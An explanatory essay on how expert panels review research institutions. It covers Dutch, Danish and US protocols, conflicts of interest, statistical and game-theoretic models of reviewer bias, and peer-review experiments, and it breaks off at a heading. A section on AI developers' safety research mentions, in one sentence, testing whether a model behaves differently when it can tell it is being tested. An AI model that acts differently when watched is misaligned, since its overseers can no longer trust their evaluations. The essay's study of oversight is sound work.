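# Expert panel review of an institution's own research: independence and insider conflicts

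## How an expert panel reviews a research institution

An expert panel review is an assessment of a research institution by a small group of specialists, most of them from the institution's own field. The panel reads a self-assessment, in which the institution describes and judges its own work. It then makes a site visit, with presentations, interviews and private discussion, and writes a report. The commissioning body orders the review, appoints the panel and receives the report. It can be a ministry or a funder, and quite often it is the institution itself.

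Universities, academies and government laboratories rely on expert panels because few people outside a field can tell good work in it from bad. A university board can count its neuroscientists' papers, but it will struggle to judge whether they are asking worthwhile questions. Another neuroscientist can judge that, but has probably applied to the same funders, trained under people the institution's staff know, and absorbed the same ideas about what a good experiment looks like. People in science policy have long asked whether such reviewers judge accurately, and whether rules can make up for what they share with the people they review. The same questions now arise for companies that study the dangers of the AI systems they build.

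### A Dutch review from start to finish

Dutch reviews are a convenient example because their rules are public, down to the week each document is due. The rules are in VSNU, KNAW and NWO's *Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021–2027* (2020). VSNU is the association of Dutch universities (now called Universities of the Netherlands), KNAW is the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and NWO is the national research council. Every research unit at the universities and at the institutes of KNAW and NWO is reviewed every six years. A unit can be a department, an institute or a cluster of groups, as long as it has its own strategy and, normally, at least ten full-time equivalents of permanent research staff. According to Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 2*, a post on a Leiden University research blog, this protocol is the fourth since joint protocols began in 2003.

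The commissioning body is the board above the unit, either the university's executive board or the board of KNAW or NWO. It belongs to the same organisation as the unit, so it has its own interest in how the report turns out.

| When | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before the visit | Terms of reference | Board |
| 12–10 months before | Choice of panel and secretary | Board |
| 10–2 months before | Writing of the self-assessment | Unit |
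| 8–4 weeks before | Self-assessment goes to the panel; members sign a statement of impartiality | Board and panel |
| 1–2 days | Site visit | Panel and unit |
| 8 weeks after | Draft report goes to the unit | Panel |
| 10 weeks after | Corrections of fact | Unit |
| 20 weeks after | Final report goes to the board | Panel |
| 20–22 weeks after | Position document | Board |
| Within 6 months | Publication | Board |

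The panel's instructions, called the terms of reference, set out the criteria and describe the unit. The board can add its own questions. Under the University of Groningen's *Research Assessment Protocol* (2021), for example, if a unit has fewer than ten full-time equivalents of senior research staff, the board always asks the panel what that size means for the unit's viability and visibility.

The board appoints the panel, but the unit under review often proposes names. The unit may nominate a chair and members for the board's approval, or the board may choose a chair first and then consult the chair and the unit about the other members. Before appointing anyone, the board shows the unit the final list and asks whether the unit considers the panel able to judge its work. At the academy's own institutes, under KNAW's *Manual for research assessments of the Academy institutes* (2022), the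 institute's director proposes a longlist, the institute's scientific committee comments on it, and the academy's board decides. Panels there usually have five members. The chair receives €2,000 and the other members €1,000 each. Every Dutch panel must include a PhD candidate and a researcher in early or mid career, and it may include someone from outside academia. An independent secretary who knows the Dutch system helps with procedure and drafting but has no part in the judgement.

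Meanwhile, the unit writes a self-assessment of at most 20 pages, excluding appendices and case studies. It must be a connected argument covering the unit's aims over the past six years, its approach, its results and its plans for the next six. The unit picks its own indicators, but should explain why it leaves out any that are common in its field. It may not use the Journal Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. It must include tables on staff, funding and PhD candidates, and an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Others may review the text before the panel sees it. At Groningen, for example, the faculty board must approve it, and a university committee then suggests improvements.

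The unit also drafts the programme of the site visit, together with the panel's chair and secretary, and the panel can ask for changes. The visit can open with a private meeting in which the members compare their views of the papers. They then interview the unit's management, the heads of its groups, staff with and without tenure, PhD candidates and, where useful, outside partners. The panel talks to staff without supervision. KNAW adds a meeting with the institute's works council, which represents its employees. Towards the end, the panel meets privately again to agree on a provisional judgement. The chair may give the unit a short spoken impression of this judgement, which the unit should not publish.

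The panel judges the unit on three criteria. Research quality concerns the unit's contribution to scientific knowledge over the past six years, and its reputation and leadership in the field. Societal relevance concerns economic, social, cultural or educational effects outside science, which may stem from research much older than six years. Viability concerns the future, and depends on whether the unit's aims remain worthwhile and whether its strategy, leadership and resources are good enough to reach them. For each criterion, the panel also considers open science, PhD training, academic culture (including research integrity) and personnel policy.

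The panel measures the unit against the unit's own aims on all three criteria. Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 4* (2021) traces this principle back almost 20 years and connects it with the protocol's change of name from "Standard" to "Strategy". On its own, the principle would reward a unit for aiming low, so VSNU, KNAW and NWO let panels judge whether the aims are sufficient and appropriate.

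Panels now give their verdict only in words, whereas earlier panels also gave scores. For example, in a report commissioned by KNAW (2025), the panel reviewing the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience for 2018–2024 congratulated the institute on its strategies but warned that moving into psychiatric research and open science might cost more than the institute expected. Panel members should try to reach consensus, and the report must record any disagreement that remains.

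After the visit, the unit may correct factual errors in the draft and send the board a written response. The board then publishes the report together with a summary of the self-assessment, the case studies and a position document in which it says what it will do about the findings. Under Groningen's protocol, a board that dislikes the report may ask the panel for clarification, and the panel must answer but need not change its assessment. The board cannot reject the report, but it can ignore the judgement and give its reasons in the position document. It can also ask the panel to move the most disputed parts into a confidential letter to management, which keeps them from the public without changing the panel's opinion.

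The board and the unit handle follow-up and discuss progress at least once a year, or every six months at KNAW's institutes. The panel has no further role, and the protocol advises against mid-term reviews because of the workload. According to the Research on Research Institute, units and university leaders still use the reports to push for organisational change.

The three organisations published a successor protocol in March 2026, covering 2027–2033. According to NWO, their boards had approved the text by the end of 2025. Upstream's *Research evaluation in the Netherlands to embrace open research information* describes the basic approach as unchanged, but stresses that indicators should now come from open databases such as OpenAlex, where possible, instead of commercial ones. Leiden University is keeping the old protocol until the end of 2026 and will switch by 1 January 2027, though institutes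 due for review in 2026 may already use the new one.

### Danish and American designs

At the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), the department under review nominates the whole panel. DTU's *Evaluation panel and nomination of panel members* calls for four to six members, depending on the department's size, who should preferably work outside Denmark. The department also proposes a first and second choice for chair, and leadership skills matter more than academic prominence in that role. The department declares past collaborations with each nominee, and the university then searches for joint publications to find any the department missed. The Provost may disqualify a candidate whose ties cast doubt on the evaluation's independence. Before and after the visit, all contact between the panel and the department goes through a central coordinator.

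This arrangement identifies co-authors but not nominees whom the department chose because they are known to admire its kind of work.

Government laboratories in the United States have long paid an outside body to run their reviews. The National Research Council's *Assessment at the National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes one such arrangement in 2012. The council, an arm of the National Academies, worked under contract to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST suggested reviewers, but the council made the final selection. A panel of about 15 to 20 people reviewed each NIST laboratory, splitting into groups of roughly three to match the laboratory's divisions. The small groups generally spent a day with their NIST counterparts, and the full panel then met for another day and a half, mostly in closed session. A panel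 could not review everything, so the two sides negotiated which projects it would cover, giving the most weight to the needs of NIST's management.

For the Army Research Laboratory, the council appointed six panels that visited every year and reported every two years. Their tasks included judging whether the work matched that of leading federal, university and industrial laboratories. Only panels that return can see whether a laboratory has changed, and the council recommends staggered appointments so that some experience carries over from one review to the next. But members who come back each year probably get to know the staff, and may find it harder to criticize them harshly.

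The National Research Council's *Best Practices in Assessment of Research and Development Organizations* (2012) describes different approaches to independence at other American laboratories. The Air Force had a standing science board that chose reviewers from outside the service and gave each directorate a full week. The Naval Research Laboratory picked its own panels and, in the council's words, "asserts that these members are unbiased". Sandia National Laboratories paid the University of Texas to convene panels, although Sandia's management had a say in the selection and the university held two seats on the board of the company that ran the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health had formal boards of outside advisers for their own laboratories. The council concluded that no single best way exists.

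### What a panel can learn, and from what

An institution controls some of a panel's sources more than others. It has the least control over publications, because editors and referees elsewhere have already judged them. Publications show what the institution has added to knowledge and how it compares with its peers, but they appear some time after the research and omit failed experiments that nobody wrote up.

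The self-assessment shows what the institution was trying to do, which a list of papers cannot, and whether its leaders can identify their own weaknesses. But the institution selects the evidence. J. Stephen Rottler, then Sandia's chief technology officer, told a National Research Council workshop in 2012 that institutions try to be objective in their self-assessments, but that these are inherently limited. In a Dutch self-assessment, the compulsory tables are harder to slant than the narrative. One table shows how many of each year's new PhD candidates graduated on time and how many dropped out.

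Interviews with junior staff can expose a gap between policy and practice. In one of the sample passages that VSNU, KNAW and NWO supply for panel reports, the panel has read a university's policies on diversity, research conduct and talent and has talked openly with PhD candidates and postdocs. It concludes that the unit's management knows the policies but that they are "still not daily practice" in the committees that decide on promotions, a finding that no document from management would have contained. An obvious weakness of such interviews is that a PhD candidate in a group of five may doubt that a critical remark will stay anonymous.

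Deliberating in private lets panel members share their own views. A member who found a group's statistics poor can say so without the director in the room and learn whether the others noticed it too. A specialist in one part of the field also has to persuade colleagues who know less about it, or give way.

### Grant review, audit and replication

An expert panel reviews a whole institution, both its past and its plans, whereas grant review judges a proposal, usually before the work begins, and decides who gets money. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research but runs no laboratories, sends proposals to outside experts for grant review. In the Netherlands, a panel's verdict on an institution does not directly set funding.

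A compliance audit establishes whether an organisation followed stated rules. According to the National Research Council, the foundation has this too, with advisory committees periodically having the grant files checked to see whether staff followed procedure. The files can be in perfect order even if the funded research is mediocre.

Replication means repeating a study, or rerunning its analysis, to see whether the result holds. Panels do not do this, and could not in a two-day visit. An expert reader can suspect that a finding will not hold up, but only repeating the study can settle it. Another of the Dutch sample passages, for example, criticises a unit with strong outside partnerships because its work seems to lack the rigour for "convincing (reproducible?) results".

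### Independence and conflicts

Reviewers are independent to the extent that the institution they review does not control their appointment, pay, access, conclusions or publication. A panel can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. At Groningen, the board cannot make a panel change its conclusions, but the panel is less independent in appointment and pay, because the faculty under review proposes the panel's members and pays all the costs.

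A conflict of interest is a specific financial, professional or personal stake that could sway a reviewer's judgement. A panel member who wrote a paper last year with the head of the institute has one. Dutch panel members sign a statement that they have no such conflict. The accompanying guidance lists friendship, recent collaboration and material advantage among the interests to consider.

A reviewer has an insider conflict when belonging to the field or network under review could sway their judgement, even if they have no personal stake in the institution. For example, a neuroscientist may never have met anyone at the institute, but her own grants may depend on the same costly imaging method. A report that concluded the method had no future would hurt her as well. She can still sign the statement of impartiality in good faith, because the sample versions for universities and for KNAW cover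 ties to the unit under review. Her ties to the field qualified her for the panel, since VSNU, KNAW and NWO want experts "well acquainted with the unit's research field". They concede that such experts may well have a working relationship with the unit too.

Recusal is a reviewer's withdrawal from a judgement in which they have a conflict of interest. A panel member who once supervised a group leader, for example, would leave the room while the panel discusses that leader's group and would write nothing about it. Recusal works when the conflict is limited to one group or question. But the neuroscientist with the imaging grants would have to recuse herself from most of the review, and so would nearly everyone else qualified to carry it out.

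### The safety research of AI developers

Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Its internal safety research covers its models' risks and the measures meant to reduce them. A typical study might test whether a model gives useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

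Developers present such work in two main forms. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. The developer starts with a claim, for example that a model cannot cause a serious cyberattack when customers use it under certain safeguards. The developer then divides that claim into smaller ones (the tests would have revealed the ability, the safeguards would stop its use) and gives evidence for each. Unlike a safety case, a risk report may conclude that the danger is considerable.

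A developer's documents resemble a self-assessment, but a panel at a neuroscience institute can read the published papers behind the institute's self-assessment, while much of the evidence behind the developer's documents is not public. There are good reasons to withhold some of it. Detailed results on weapons could help someone build them, a full description of a safeguard helps people get around it, and records of real use contain customers' private conversations. Other reasons are commercial, since training methods are trade secrets and the model under study may not be on sale yet. A company may also prefer not to publish results that embarrass it. When a company redacts a report, removing information before publication, it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these reasons applies.

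An outside reader who wants to check the argument needs access that only the developer can give. An assessor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, evidence or practices. An embedded assessor also places its own staff inside the company, with access to internal systems or people. Secret work can still undergo expert review. According to the National Research Council, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, has used outside panels whose reports circulated only within the US Department of Energy. But the government owned the laboratory and read the reports. A private developer decides who sees the evidence, unless a law or contract requires it to show more.

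## What reviewers from the same field know and want: the theory

Reviewers from an institution's own field usually make smaller mistakes about its work than outsiders do. But their mistakes may all be in the same direction, and adding more such reviewers to the panel doesn't correct that.

Suppose each reviewer scores the institution on a ten-point scale. The score is the institution's true quality, plus a bias b that all the reviewers share, plus an individual error. The individual errors average zero and have standard deviation s, which measures their typical size. They are also independent, so one reviewer's error gives no clue to another's. If the panel averages the scores of n reviewers, the result misses the truth by b plus the average of the n individual errors. The expected square of that miss is

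b² + s²/n

More reviewers shrink the second term, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The first term stays the same however many there are.

In this example, insiders share a bias that makes them rate their own field almost a point too high (b = 0.8), but their individual errors are fairly small (s = 1). Outsiders have no shared bias (b = 0) but know less, so their individual errors are larger (s = 2). With four reviewers, the expected squared error is 0.64 + 1/4 = 0.89 for insiders and 4/4 = 1.00 for outsiders. With five, the outsiders do better, at 0.80 against 0.84. The last column of the table drops the assumption that the outsiders' errors are independent.

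| Reviewers | Insiders | Outsiders, independent errors | Outsiders, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The panel size at which outsiders overtake insiders depends heavily on b, the insiders' bias. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.8, a panel of outsiders would need 19 members to beat a panel of insiders of the same size. That is the size of a large panel at NIST and almost four times the size of the usual panel at a Dutch academy institute.

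Nobody can estimate b from the scores alone. If five insiders all give an 8, s is small, but they would agree just as closely if the institution deserved a 7. Estimating b requires a separate measure of quality, and researchers have attempted this for grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. If the same insiders score two groups in their field, b cancels out when a board compares the groups, but not when the board asks whether neuroscience deserves money that could go to chemistry, or when a regulator asks whether a system is safe enough to use.

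Outsiders' errors may not be independent either. Five chemists reviewing a neuroscience institute could all miss the same flaw because none of them knows how badly head movement distorts a brain scan. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the variance in each outsider's error (0.8 out of 4) comes from shared ignorance. That part does not shrink as the panel grows, and it is larger than the insiders' 0.64, so the outsiders are less accurate at every panel size. With panels of five, the outsiders stop being more accurate than the insiders once they share just over 1 per cent of their error variance.

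In this example, mixed panels do better than all-insider or all-outsider panels. Two insiders and three independent outsiders have an expected squared error of 0.66, because the outsiders dilute the bias and the insiders reduce the noise. Replacing just one of five insiders with an outsider cuts the error from 0.84 to 0.73, and with only one outsider, shared ignorance among outsiders is not a problem.

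Averaging is only a rough model of what a panel does. Members talk before they write, and a confident member can sway the others, so even insiders' individual errors are probably less independent than the formula assumes.

### Three sources of insider conflict

Personal ties, dependence on the reviewed institution, and the field's shared interests and assumptions can each bias an insider's judgement.

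Personal ties, including friendships, former students, co-authors and old quarrels, differ from one panel member to the next. In a randomly drawn panel, one member's friendship might offset another's grudge, so the ties would behave like individual error. When the institution proposes the members, it can choose its friends, and the ties then add to the shared bias.

Recusal can remove a personal tie, but it leaves the panel with one fewer reader. Suppose one of the five insiders would score the institute two points higher than her colleagues because she trained its director. The panel's expected squared error rises from 0.84 to 1.64. If she withdraws, the remaining four have an error of 0.89. If her tie added only a tenth of a point, though, recusal would do slightly more harm than good, because losing a reader would increase the error more than removing the tie would reduce it.

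Dependence means that a reviewer needs something from the institution, such as money, equipment, data or a future job. A physicist may need time on the particle accelerator that the laboratory under review runs. One or two members in that position can withdraw, but if nearly every specialist uses the same accelerator, recusal would empty the panel. A similar problem could arise in AI safety if most researchers depend on a few developers. Recusal also doesn't solve the problem of the reviewer's fee, because a replacement would get the same fee from the same payer. The €1,000 that a member receives at a Dutch academy institute probably sways few professors, but a firm whose income comes from reviews has to think about its next contract.

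The field's common interests are harder to deal with, because most of the people who could replace the neuroscientist with the imaging grants share her stake in the method. The field's assumptions can bias a panel even when nobody has anything to gain. If everyone in a field regards experiments on eight animals as normal, an honest panel will not mark an institute down for them. A reviewer who does not know she is making an assumption can hardly declare it as she would a grant. If another neuroscientist replaces her, b remains 0.8. Someone trained in another field could lower b, but would also tend to make larger individual errors.

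### What the institution chooses to show

So far the reviewers have differed only in how they read the evidence, but the institution selects much of that evidence when it writes its self-assessment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of strategic communication into those of verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie, and those of cheap talk, where they can say anything without penalty. A self-assessment contains both kinds of statement. Reviewers can check a table of PhD graduation rates against the university's records, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the institute's leaders are inspiring.

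There is an argument that an institution cannot gain by withholding verifiable information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

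The same reasoning applies to graduation rates. Suppose that institutions' rates range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and that readers at first assume an institution that doesn't publish its rate is average, at 50. Every institution above 50 then gains by publishing. That leaves only the lower half silent, with an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst institution has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several facts about a product and chooses which to report. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad news, so the salesman's best response is to report everything that matters.

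The argument depends on conditions that an expert panel only partly meets. One is that readers can easily understand and check a statement. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who has made real advances in treating ulcers. To explain them to a patient, the doctor might have to teach four years of medical school. The doctor could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that claim is impossible to check. A fellow specialist would need only a short explanation of the advances. Insiders can therefore check claims that outsiders would have to take on trust, an advantage that the error formula leaves out.

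Readers must also know that the institution has the evidence. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves the case where the buyer cannot to others. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

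A numerical example shows how this stops the unravelling. Suppose 75 of 100 institutions have repeated their own main experiments to see what share of the results hold up. The shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the other 25 institutions, which never checked, would have had the same spread. Institutions that found more than 33 per cent publish their figures. The 25 that found less say nothing, and readers cannot distinguish them from the 25 that never checked. The hidden figures average 17 per cent and the unknown ones 50, so readers should estimate 33 per cent for any institution that publishes no figure. An institution whose true figure is 5 per cent benefits from that estimate and has no reason to disclose its result. An institution that never checked also gets an estimate of 33 per cent, even if its work is excellent.

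Grossman's result holds more closely the more certain readers are that the evidence exists. The compulsory tables in a Dutch self-assessment help because panels know what to look for. An insider can also notice that a paper lacks a control experiment that any competent laboratory would have run. Readers of an AI developer's risk report are in a weaker position if they do not know how many tests the developer ran.

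Length limits give an institution an innocent reason to report selectively. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. An institute limited to 20 pages will likewise describe its best studies. The panel can allow for this, because the studies left out are presumably no better than the weakest one included, but it needs to know how many were left out. It can infer much less about the typical study from the ten best of 400 than from the ten best of 20.

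Grossman suggests that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when nobody can check quality in advance. A car maker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if a car breaks down, and that promise would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. An institution can do something similar by stating aims specific enough for the next panel to check whether it met them. But this promise is weak, because the institution may face little penalty for missing its aims.

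### What a site visit adds

During a site visit, a panel can check claims it would otherwise have to accept, for example by asking to see the raw data behind a figure. It can also learn what evidence exists. A PhD candidate may mention in passing that her group repeated its best-known experiment last year, and the panel can then ask for the result.

Suppose that panels visit all 100 institutions and uncover a hidden result half the time. A panel that has looked and found nothing has less reason to suspect concealment, so its estimate for a silent institution rises from 33 to 39 per cent. That makes silence slightly more attractive, and the number of institutions that withhold their results rises from 25 to 29. But the panels uncover about half of those results, leaving roughly 15 hidden. Visits help on balance in this example, and they would help more if panels also penalised concealment.

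*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes settings in which people reveal less when their audience has better outside information, and the audience can end up worse off. If a panel relies on its visit to catch omissions, the institution could therefore leave more out of its self-assessment.

### What the panel tells the board

The panel's report is itself advice from an expert who may have an interest, addressed to a board that often cannot check it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this kind of advice. An expert knows the truth, a decision-maker acts on what the expert says, and the two want somewhat different decisions. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing behaviour alone, the expert reports only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the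 theorem and corrected the proof.)

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The board wants its rating to match the true quality, while the panel, treated here as one expert, wants the rating to be 10 points too high. If the board believed exact scores, the panel would add 10. The board would learn to subtract 10, and the panel would add more, until the board could learn nothing from exact scores. The board can still learn from broad categories, because moving up a whole category would exaggerate more than the panel wants.

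Wolitzky (2024) gives the equation for the cut-off points in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT. Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the expert and the decision-maker want. With a gap of 10 points, the panel can report at most two ranges, 0 to 30 and 30 to 100. The board rates the institution 15 in the lower range and 65 in the upper one. If true quality is 30, the panel would like a rating of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the panel has no reason to prefer either message. With a gap of 5 points, it can report up to three ranges, with cut-offs near 13 and 47. With a gap of 25 or more, it cannot tell the board anything useful. Praise from an interested panel is less precise than criticism because the top range is always the widest.

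The panel also loses from this. A board that knows about the bias corrects for it, so on average the bias doesn't raise the rating and only makes the panel's advice vaguer. With two ranges, the board's expected squared error is about 308 when the top score is 100. An honest outsider whose errors had a standard deviation of 17 points would know much less than the panel but give the board a slightly lower expected squared error, 289.

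These results assume that the expert knows the truth and that the board knows what the expert wants. Reviewers who share a field's blind spots believe what they write, and if the board does not suspect a bias, it will accept their inflated score as accurate. The error formula describes that situation better. Even when both sides know about the bias, they may not reach the most informative equilibrium, because there is always another in which the panel says nothing useful and the board ignores it.

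Separate advice from several experts can reveal more. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers report independently and the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with a decision both dislike. Each adviser then does best to tell the truth if the other does, although Wolitzky cautions that the set-up is not necessarily realistic. A Dutch panel deliberates together and tries to reach consensus, so its board can compare the members' views this way only if the report records a disagreement.

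Even a strongly biased expert can give useful comparisons. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants a buyer to take one of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a panel that wants money for neuroscience, whoever gets it, could still tell a board truthfully which of two neuroscience groups is stronger. But Wolitzky doubts that the result holds if the seller even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods. A reviewer with a friend in one of the two groups has such a preference, so recusal would help in that case.

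## Experiments on reviewers' agreement and loyalty

The error formula has two unknowns, which are how much individual reviewers differ and how much bias they share. Researchers can measure the first by giving the same work to several reviewers. The second is harder to measure because there is usually no correct score to compare with, but researchers can experimentally vary one thing about the reviewers, such as who hires them, and see whether their judgements change.

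### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 with 170 of the conference's 1,678 submissions, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). By 2021 the conference was more than five times as large, and some researchers complained that its reviews had become a lottery. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as they report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The organizers assigned reviewers to the two committees at random. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers from each committee, and the reviewers did not know that a second committee existed.

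The 2021 committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Each accepted about 200 papers, but only 99 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent. In 2014 the committees had disagreed on 26 per cent, so the conference's growth had not made its reviews noticeably less consistent.

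Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48 per cent of responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way, in 45 per cent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite conclusions.

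The committees were especially bad at agreeing on the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common (chance alone would have produced about one). They also had trouble agreeing on which papers raised ethical concerns, with one flagging 23, the other 22, and both flagging the same three.

An expert panel writes a report instead of accepting or rejecting an institution, so the borderline cases matter less. The reviewers' scores are a better comparison. The correlation between the two committees' average initial scores was 0.575, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. If r is the correlation between two individual reviewers, the correlation between the averages of two groups of n reviewers is

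nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three reviewers in each group, 0.575 implies an r of about 0.31. With the same r, groups of five, the usual panel size at a Dutch academy institute, would reach about 0.69. Panels also spend longer on an institute than conference reviewers spend on a paper, but they have far more to judge in that time.

Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't prove that the committees were right, because a bias common to all machine-learning researchers would make them agree more.

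### Grant reviewers before and after they talk

Reviewers seemed to agree even less in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its 43 reviewers scored and critiqued 25 real applications, and most read two each. The main measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than the reviewers. The estimate for a single reviewer was zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.14). In this sample, an application's score seemed to depend more on who read it than on the research it proposed.

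However, all 25 applications had won funding in real life. According to UW–Madison, the university where the researchers worked, one batch had succeeded immediately and the other after revision. This matters because reliability depends on how much the applications differ:

reliability = variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance in reviewers' errors)

Suppose that, among applications of every standard, the variance in quality and the variance in reviewers' errors are both 4, so reliability is 0.5. If only strong applications remain and the variance in their quality is 0.4, reliability falls to 0.09, even though the reviewers are as good as before. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a later analysis of applications of every standard, which put the reliability of several reviewers' combined scores at around 0.6. But the narrow range of quality probably doesn't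 fully explain low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. Agreement was still low, although half of the 48 had not won funding.

Panels might reliably notice a failing institute but disagree about which of two good ones is better. This matters because a national academy presumably has few terrible institutes, so its panels mostly compare good ones. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, a study of records rather than an experiment, pairs of reviewers made the same funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones.

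The 2018 experiment measured reviewers' opinions before they met. Pier et al. (2017) had already used mock NIH review panels to study what happens when reviewers meet. Carnes and Pier (2017) presented the results as values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
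| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. If members had settled on the average of their first scores, panels should have agreed with each other more than individuals did, because averages are less noisy. By the formula for groups, averaging three reviewers' scores would have raised agreement from 0.08 to about 0.2. Instead, each panel seems to have moved towards whatever its own members found persuasive. The gap between the expected 0.2 and the observed −0.05 is not large for a small experiment, and panels that had more time and could question the applicants might have done better.

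Boards that take consensus as a sign of accuracy can be misled, because a unanimous report doesn't show whether five panel members independently saw the same weakness or one of them convinced the other four. If a board collected the members' scores before their first meeting, it could at least see how much they had disagreed.

Reviewers may also be influenced more by harsh colleagues than by generous ones. In the field experiment *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, researchers showed evaluators other reviewers' scores, choosing at random whether those scores were higher or lower than the evaluator's own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If this happens in a panel too, a severe member could partly offset an insider's friendliness, but could also lead the panel to reject an unusual research programme.

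### Reviewers who know the subject best

The numerical example for the error formula assumed that insiders rate their own field 0.8 points too high and that outsiders make larger individual errors. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested similar assumptions at an American medical school, and the results matched neither.

The experimenters changed the rules of a real grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases, which attracted 150 short proposals, each from one author. The evaluators were 142 accomplished researchers at the school, about a third of whom had published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. The experimenters measured how far each proposal was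 from each evaluator's work by comparing standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's publications.

Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. After allowing for differences in proposal quality and evaluator generosity, they scored the proposals most distant from their own work 0.86 points higher than the closest ones (standard error 0.33). This is about the same size as the bias in the example, but in the opposite direction.

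Specialists may be harsher because they see more flaws or because they want to hold back competitors. Boudreau and colleagues favour the first explanation. Scores rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's expertise, whereas evaluators protecting their territory would be expected to give especially low scores to the very closest proposals, or to those that were both close and new. The effect was also no different for new ideas or senior evaluators. These tests are indirect, since a mild rivalry that weakened steadily with distance would produce much the same pattern.

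Distant evaluators' scores were also no more scattered than those of specialists. That doesn't mean they were equally accurate, because a reviewer who understands little and gives every proposal a six has no scatter. When the researchers simulated a ranking based on the closest experts alone, the average proposal moved by almost 32 places out of 150. They argue that the specialists' ranking was more meaningful, especially among the best proposals, but nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may have been too harsh or the others too generous.

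The experiment provides some evidence that insiders are not automatically lenient toward their own subject, but it removed most of their reasons to be. The evaluators could not see which proposals came from friends, and the proposals they compared were competing for the same money. In contrast, a neuroscientist reviewing a neuroscience institute knows whose work it is, and a good report may help her whole field. Records from NIH committees, where applicants' names are visible, suggest that close connections help an applicant. The evaluators were also all medical researchers at one school, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a chemist would judge neuroscience.

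The most novel proposals also received lower scores, an estimated 2.7 points or so below the least novel. Most of this difference came from the top fifth of proposals for novelty. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may have been worse. If they weren't, an institute with an unusual strategy would have reason to fear an expert panel, even one whose members have no personal conflict of interest.

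### Experts who think they have a side

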